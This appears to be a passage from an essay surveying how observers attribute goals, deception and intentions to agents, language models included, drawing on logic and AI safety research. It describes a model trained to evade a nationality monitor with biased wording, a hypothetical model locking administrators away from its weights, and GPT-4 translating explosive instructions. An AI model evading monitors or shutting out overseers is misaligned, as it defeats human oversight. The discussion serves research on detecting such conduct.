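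Their last objection is that these measures usually treat one agent as acting alone. Suppose two mice want the same cheese and can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. What the other should do depends on which is true, and the first mouse's choice may depend on what it expects the other to think. Researchers can model this as a game, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges among several agents instead of starting from a goal inside each one.

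They also doubt that looking inside a system removes the observer's choices. They describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Xu and Rivera used examples from networks trained with either frequent or sparse feedback, and treated the sparse-feedback networks as goal-directed. Because the classifier learns from examples, the researchers don't have to define a goal in advance. But they still have to decide which networks to label goal-directed, and how to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one.

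Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The people who designed the measures largely agree. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and their probability subjective. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence provided by the chosen variables, and that a system may have goals even without such evidence. But a measure that depends on the observer's choices isn't arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will get the same score for the mouse, and either could be wrong about what it does next.

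### Measuring a language model

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative, because the text is the model's behaviour and any deterministic system is perfectly directed towards its own behaviour. The observer needs a result outside the text, such as a change to a file. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a model on a server that might be trying to keep administrators away from its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

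Suppose that in each of ten test runs, the model can finish its task with either of two commands, one of which also locks the administrators out. In eight runs, it chooses the command that locks them out. The score is 0.19 per run, as for the mouse, or about 1.9 in total, so the best-fitting version of the goal makes the ten choices about seven times as likely as guessing does. This is modest evidence, especially because the observer chose β after seeing the results. The model might also prefer that command for another reason, for example because it was more common in the training text.

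The model's instructions matter too. A model might lock administrators out or let them in, depending on what the prompt tells it to do. If both prompts are equally common, the model scores zero for the goal of locking administrators out but the maximum for the goal of doing what the prompt says. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the variables for any system that takes its goals from its input.

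Scores for several goals might also help an observer distinguish incoherent failures from systematic ones. The more random mistakes an agent makes, the lower it should score for every goal, as happened in the grid with the cliff. If the observer included the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' maze among the variables, the agent might score positively for getting the key, but the score wouldn't explain why the key attracted the agent.

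### Reflex or strategy

The difference between a device and an agent matters when a model misleads someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these, because each label depends on what the model believes and wants.

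A scheme adapted from research on animals distinguishes three kinds of deception. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player's bluff is the only strategic deception of the three, because she chooses it based on what she expects her opponent to conclude and would play differently if she expected something else.

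A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden could be like either the opossum or the poker player. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably just acting out of habit.

The same question arises about a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to assess loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application, and another copy of the model read the summary and decided. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning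 to hide information, or it may only have had a reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question.

Researchers could adapt the test with the dog by telling the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries and seeing whether it starts to mention nationality openly. If it does, its choice of words probably depended on what it expected the monitor to notice. If nothing changes, a reflex becomes a more likely explanation, although the model may not have believed them.

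### Uncertain about beliefs and goals together

McGregor and colleagues point out that behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's preferences unless we know its beliefs, and that we can't infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values. With language models, observers are often unsure of both. Smith and colleagues think that the beliefs and goals of current models may even be underdetermined, so that there is no single correct attribution.

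Suppose a model tells one user that the 9:15 to Leeds is full. In another conversation, after a long prompt, it tells a different user that the 9:15 has seats. At least four descriptions fit the second answer.

| What the model believes | What it is doing |
|---|---|
| the 9:15 is full | trying to mislead the user |
| the 9:15 is full | playing a dishonest character from the prompt |
| the 9:15 has seats, because the prompt changed its mind | trying to inform the user |
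| nothing in particular about the 9:15 | giving an answer that training has tied to a phrase in the prompt |

Smith and colleagues discuss all of these possibilities, and only the first is clearly strategic deception. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario to get it to deceive, because its usual, honest character rarely does. But the model may then treat the scenario as role-play. Smith and colleagues also find that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may therefore be honest in both.

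Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by telling the model what to aim for, as Smolin and Wilder did, but this works only if the model adopts that goal. A model with a different goal might have given answers that seemed to come from a different belief.

Conversations are especially hard to interpret because a model's statements are also actions. "The 9:15 has seats" may report what the model believes, or it may be a way of getting the user to the station at the wrong time. The observer could ask the model to buy the ticket itself, so that success no longer depends on what the user believes. A model that wants to get the user to Leeds and believes the 9:15 is full should try a different train. But a model that wants the user to miss a meeting might try to book the 9:15 because it believes the train is full. The observer therefore still needs to know the model's goal to infer its belief from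 the purchase.

Some researchers try to detect lies instead of deception. They then have to establish whether a model says something it believes to be false, but not what it is trying to achieve. Others label examples by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but think it may not be a complete solution for later ones. They also discuss training a model to deceive. Researchers then know what they rewarded, but they still have to find out whether the model learned a strategy or a reflex.

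### Whether language models have goals at all

Some philosophers think that observers shouldn't attribute such states to language models at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions. They conclude that the words are meaningless because language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a program that prints "the 9:15 has seats" hasn't asserted anything, so it can't have lied.

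This argument is mainly a problem for attributions that rely on what a model says. An observer can still test whether a goal predicts which commands the model runs or which tickets it buys, because those actions have effects whether or not the model's words mean anything. But most tests of language models, including Smolin and Wilder's, use answers in words. An observer who accepted the argument could still use some answers to predict others, but couldn't treat any of them as stating what the model believes.

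Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a milder form of scepticism, on which language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information but can't create new content. The obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer this by showing how a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from.

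They think new names are a harder problem. Suppose a model makes up a name for something and then uses the name consistently. No earlier text used the name for that thing, so it is hard to see where its reference could have come from. One explanation is that the model itself means something by the name, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. A sceptic could answer that the name refers to nothing until a human reader adopts it.

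In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into whether models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act. On representations, they argue that models meet key conditions of several theories. Roughly, on these theories, an inner state represents something because it carries information about that thing, is caused by it, shares its structure or has the function of tracking it.

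Having a goal takes more than representation, since a map represents a town but has no goals. The measures of goal-directedness bear on the second part of the question, whether a model is disposed to act as attributing a goal to it would predict. An interpretationist would say that the model has the goal if those predictions are good enough, so experiments could test Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack the right intentions. Someone who thinks that intentions require more than predictive success could accept all the results and still deny that the model intends anything.

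## Intentions and the consequences an agent does not intend

The booking program may want its user to reach Leeds before noon and believe that the 8:40 and the 8:50 would both get her there, without having settled on either. Once it settles on the 8:40, an observer can also predict that it will look for a seat on that train, stop comparing it with the 8:50, and order a taxi that gets her to the station in time. These predictions depend on the program's intention, because its belief and goal fit the 8:50 just as well.

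### Plans save thinking

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that agents need intentions because thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best action afresh at every moment, but a real agent has to find possible plans and weigh them while the world changes. The longer it deliberates, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date. Decision theory weighs a given list of options. The AI planners of the day searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, and mostly assumed that nothing would change before the plan was ready.

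A plan gives a limited agent a definite problem to work on. A woman who has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out how to get it, from the library or a shop. A plan also rules out options that conflict with it. If she has decided to attend a meeting, she needn't consider anything that would make her miss it, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

To be useful in this way, plans have to be fairly stable and consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. They should also be partial, because details settled far in advance often turn out to be useless. The woman can decide now to buy the book and choose how to pay when she gets to the till.

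Bratman and colleagues propose a design in which a filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current plans, and the agent weighs only the remaining options. The filter has to take much less computation than the weighing, so it may be crude. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, letting some conflicting options through and blocking some compatible ones.

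### When to reconsider

An agent that never reconsidered would carry on after its plan had become pointless. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent weighs a conflicting option against its plan. Reconsidering helps only if it leads to a change whose benefit outweighs the time spent thinking. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot that has come to replace the display tube in a faulty terminal.

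| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube could be repaired but would soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one she brought | Carries on | Yes |
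| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

No design could get all six cases right. Rosie can't tell whether reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change until she reconsiders, and if she already knew that it would, she might as well switch at once. Her designer needs a rule that takes little computation and works well on average. For example, she might reconsider whenever she is about to use an expensive part, and never when the alternatives are nearly equal. If she is more stubborn, she wastes less thought but misses more opportunities.

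In the last row, an observer who knew only what Rosie believes and wants would expect her to take the better tube. When she didn't, the observer might conclude that she preferred the worse one. An observer who knew her plan and her rule for reconsidering would have predicted her choice.

### The filling and the pain

Logicians first tried to model intention in the same way as belief, by saying that an agent intends φ if φ is true in every world in which it carries out its intentions. The agent then intends every logical consequence of what it intends, just as the agent in Hintikka's model believes every logical consequence of what it believes. If the worlds also have to be ones the agent considers possible, it intends everything it expects to happen as a result of carrying out its intentions.

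*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) retells the standard counterexample from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the procedure will hurt, so she is in pain in every world she considers possible where the dentist fills the tooth. Under the model, she therefore intends to be in pain.

This is worse than the corresponding problem for belief. A defender of Hintikka could say that his model describes what a perfect reasoner would believe, but the same defence fails for intention, because even a perfect reasoner who went to the dentist wouldn't intend the pain. Attributing that intention to a patient also leads to absurd predictions. People look for ways to achieve what they intend, reject options that conflict with it, and try again if they fail. A patient who intended to be in pain would therefore refuse an anaesthetic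 and, if the drilling didn't hurt, ask the dentist to drill again.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define intention in terms of beliefs and goals by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. A goal is persistent if the agent believes the goal hasn't been achieved yet, and will keep it until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. Roughly, an agent intends something if it has a persistent goal of bringing it about by its own action.

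In this logic, the pain is still one of the patient's goals, because she feels it in all the worlds she has chosen. But she doesn't intend it, because it isn't a persistent goal. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and drops the goal, although she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible.

The definition doesn't work for consequences that the agent will always expect. Suppose the patient will always believe that a filling takes up some of the dentist's time. Then taking up the dentist's time remains one of her goals for as long as getting the filling does, so it counts as persistent under the definition.

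*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire. It models each possible world as a tree with one past and many possible futures. Some branches represent the agent's choices, and others represent outcomes that the environment determines. Each tree the agent believes possible has a matching goal tree with some branches removed, and each goal tree has an intention tree related to it in the same way. The agent can also have goal and intention trees that match nothing it believes possible. For example, a patient who believes that fillings always hurt may have an intention tree in which her filling is painless. The dentist fills her tooth in all her intention trees, but it hurts in only some of them, so she intends the filling but not the pain.

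An agent still intends the logical consequences of its intentions, because they are true in every tree in which the original intention is fulfilled. For example, a patient who intends the dentist to fill her tooth also intends that either the dentist fills it or the surgery burns down.

Michael Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that it is irrational to intend something while believing that you won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that you will. Rao and Georgeff's *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* compares Cohen and Levesque's logic with Rao and Georgeff's own. Cohen and Levesque's captures some aspects of the thesis but doesn't handle all the side effects that arise from the agent's beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's handles all of those but captures only a weak form of the thesis. Loosening the tie between intentions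 and beliefs means an agent needn't intend the side effects it expects, but it also makes it easier for the agent to intend what it doesn't expect to happen.

Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by when they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it comes to believe that success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal. An observer who knows which kind the booking program is can predict whether it will stop trying to book the 8:40 when it learns that the train is full or that the user's meeting has been cancelled. None of the three strategies takes account of the effort of reconsidering, as Rosie's override was meant to do.

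### Two descriptions of one ticket

Khaitovich and Özgün argue that even logically or necessarily equivalent outcomes can differ in whether an agent intends them. For example, a ticket clerk works at a station where a train leaves each of the two platforms every hour. Each of the 48 daily trains is numbered by its platform and hour. A customer buying for somebody else asks for train (2;13), and the clerk intends her to get a ticket for that train. He knows that it leaves platform 2 at one o'clock, but he doesn't intend her to get a ticket for a one o'clock train, because he is only matching numbers.

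"She has a ticket for (2;13)" and "she has a ticket for the one o'clock from platform 2" are true in exactly the same worlds, so a logic that distinguishes sentences only by the worlds where they are true can't separate them. A logic that can separate them is called hyperintensional. An awareness set wouldn't explain the case properly, because the clerk is aware of when the train leaves.

The explanation that Khaitovich and Özgün prefer is that an intention answers a practical question, which they call the agent's decision problem. Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had proposed this in 2023, and represented a decision problem as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. That keeps out the pain if the patient isn't choosing between more and less painful options. But dividing the worlds by train number gives the same result as dividing them by platform and time, so the clerk would still intend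 both. Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects, and their model lists which problems each sentence would help to solve:

An agent intends φ at a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that fulfils the agent's intentions at w and bringing about φ would at least partly solve the problem the agent is working on at w.

Their proof that an agent can intend one of two equivalent sentences without intending the other uses a model with a single world, in which p and q are both true. The agent is working on a problem that p would help to solve and q wouldn't, so it intends p but not q.

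A short list of axioms provably yields every valid principle of this logic. In this logic, no agent intends both φ and not-φ, and an agent intends "φ and ψ" exactly when it intends φ and intends ψ. The logic also keeps a restricted form of closure. If an agent intends ψ, ψ can't be true without φ, and φ would help to solve the agent's current problem, then the agent also intends φ.

Because of this last axiom, the logic still counts some side effects as intended. In the model, a sentence and its negation always help to solve the same problems. Suppose the patient is deciding whether to have the filling and would like to avoid pain. "I avoid pain" helps to solve her problem, so "I am in pain" does too. If she then chooses the filling, and a filling always hurts, the logic implies that she intends the pain. This result applies to a patient who worried about the pain beforehand, but not to one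 who never considered it. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that people intend only what they believe they can control, and could reply that the pain is beyond her control once she has the filling, but she could have avoided it by declining the filling.

The logic also assumes too much reasoning. The agent intends every logical consequence of her intentions within the subjects her decision problem covers, however long it would take to derive. An observer who wants to predict an unfamiliar agent still has to find out which problem the agent is trying to solve.

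### Asking what the agent would have done otherwise

The clerk's customer could find out what he intends by asking him to imagine that she already had the ticket. He would stop looking through the pile. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine it. Both use causal models, which specify how each variable depends on others and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them. In the simplest case, an agent that does a intends the outcome o if there is an alternative a′ such that

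EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with o guaranteed)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results by the agent's own lights. In other words, if o were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer a.

Suppose the booking program takes the last seat on the 8:40, so another passenger misses the train. The program assigns 10 points to getting its user to Leeds in time, −1 to paying the fare, and −2 to leaving the other passenger behind. If it books nothing, its user won't get there.

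| What is guaranteed | Value of booking | Value of not booking |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 0 |
| the user reaches Leeds in time | 7 | 10 |
| the other passenger misses the train | 7 | −2 |

The program intends to get the user to Leeds, because it would do better not to book if she were sure to get there whether or not it booked. It doesn't intend to leave the other passenger behind, because it would still book if he were sure to miss the train anyway. By the same test, the dentist's patient doesn't intend to be in pain, because a guarantee of pain would give her no reason to cancel the filling.

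The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who gains 50 points if Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella does, and who plants a bomb where they are having lunch. Suppose the risk of prison takes away 10 points, so planting the bomb is worth 90. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so the man would still plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella, so under the simple version he intended neither death. The full definitions therefore let the observer guarantee a set of outcomes together. If both deaths are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, and the man no longer plants the bomb. Every outcome in the set counts as intended, provided that no smaller set would be enough to change his choice. This condition excludes side effects that the observer has added to the set.

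If an agent needs an intermediate result to reach its goal, it intends that result too. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetches coffee by getting beans, running the machine and resisting attempts to switch it off. It intends all three, because it would skip any step that was already taken care of.

What an agent counts as intending can depend on how the observer sets up the model. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the observer compares it with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the observer compares it with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem, in which an agent diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others.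 If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends only to hit him. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends to kill him. They accept that intention depends on the model.

Ward and colleagues correct a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables an agent means to affect, then say that it intends the best values those variables could take. Suppose an app chooses videos to keep a user watching. It scores highest when she falls asleep with it running, but it can't influence whether she falls asleep. On the earlier definition, the app intends her to watch only when she is asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affects it, so the app intends her to watch only when she is awake.

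### Consequences the agent has not foreseen

The causal model in the definition represents the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision causes that outcome. They apply this to a case from Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to murder his uncle gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill him in this way.

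A booking program that doesn't know it is taking the last seat doesn't intend to leave anyone behind. Neither does one that knows, but the two may behave differently. Telling the first program about the other passenger changes its model, whereas the second already knows about him. Once told, the first program would cancel the booking if it assigned leaving him behind a value of −12 instead of −2. The law sometimes distinguishes the two programs as well, since one notion of intent, indirect intent, covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow.

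A limited agent may also have all the information it needs to foresee a result and still fail to draw the conclusion. The program might know that one seat is left and that another passenger has asked for it, without having concluded that the other passenger will miss the train. An observer who assumes that the program believes everything that follows from its beliefs will think it foresaw this. If the program would have disliked or ignored the result, it still counts as unintended. But suppose the other passenger is the user's business rival, and his absence is worth 3 points to the program. Booking is then worth 12 points in the observer's model. If the user's arrival were guaranteed, not booking would be worth only 10 points, but if both results were guaranteed, it would be worth 13, so the program seems to have intended both. In fact the rival's absence was lucky for the program, which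 hadn't worked out that it would happen. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to estimate how far the program reasons.

### Running the test on a real system

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that doesn't require the observer to know what the agent believes or wants. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply this test to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin hadn't been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests that it had been trying to get the coin.

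Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether he should chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get him to seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas and continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered him towards "monkey" first. These are single conversations, and the researchers judged for themselves whether the meaning of the answer had changed.

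In one worrying case, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, like the nephew who didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it care more about avoiding harm than about being helpful. A further prompt could name C-4 without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that too, its refusal would not depend on the user already knowing how.

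The behavioural test is guaranteed to agree with the definition only if the agent adapts optimally to every change and never switches without a strict gain. Limited agents don't meet this condition. Rosie might keep replacing a tube after somebody else has fixed the terminal, because nothing triggered her override, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she never intended to fix the terminal. An agent may also fail to notice that the outcome is secure. To reduce both risks, the observer can secure the outcome before starting a new copy of the agent, so that the copy has not yet made a plan, and check that the copy knows the outcome is secure.

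An observer could use this method on the model that chose, in eight runs out of ten, the command that also locked the administrators out. In a new set of runs, the administrators would be locked out from the start. If the model still chose that command eight times in ten, it would probably have some other reason for choosing it. If the preference disappeared, an intention to keep the administrators out would explain its earlier choices much better, unless the news of the lockout had changed the model's behaviour as the mention of C-4 did.
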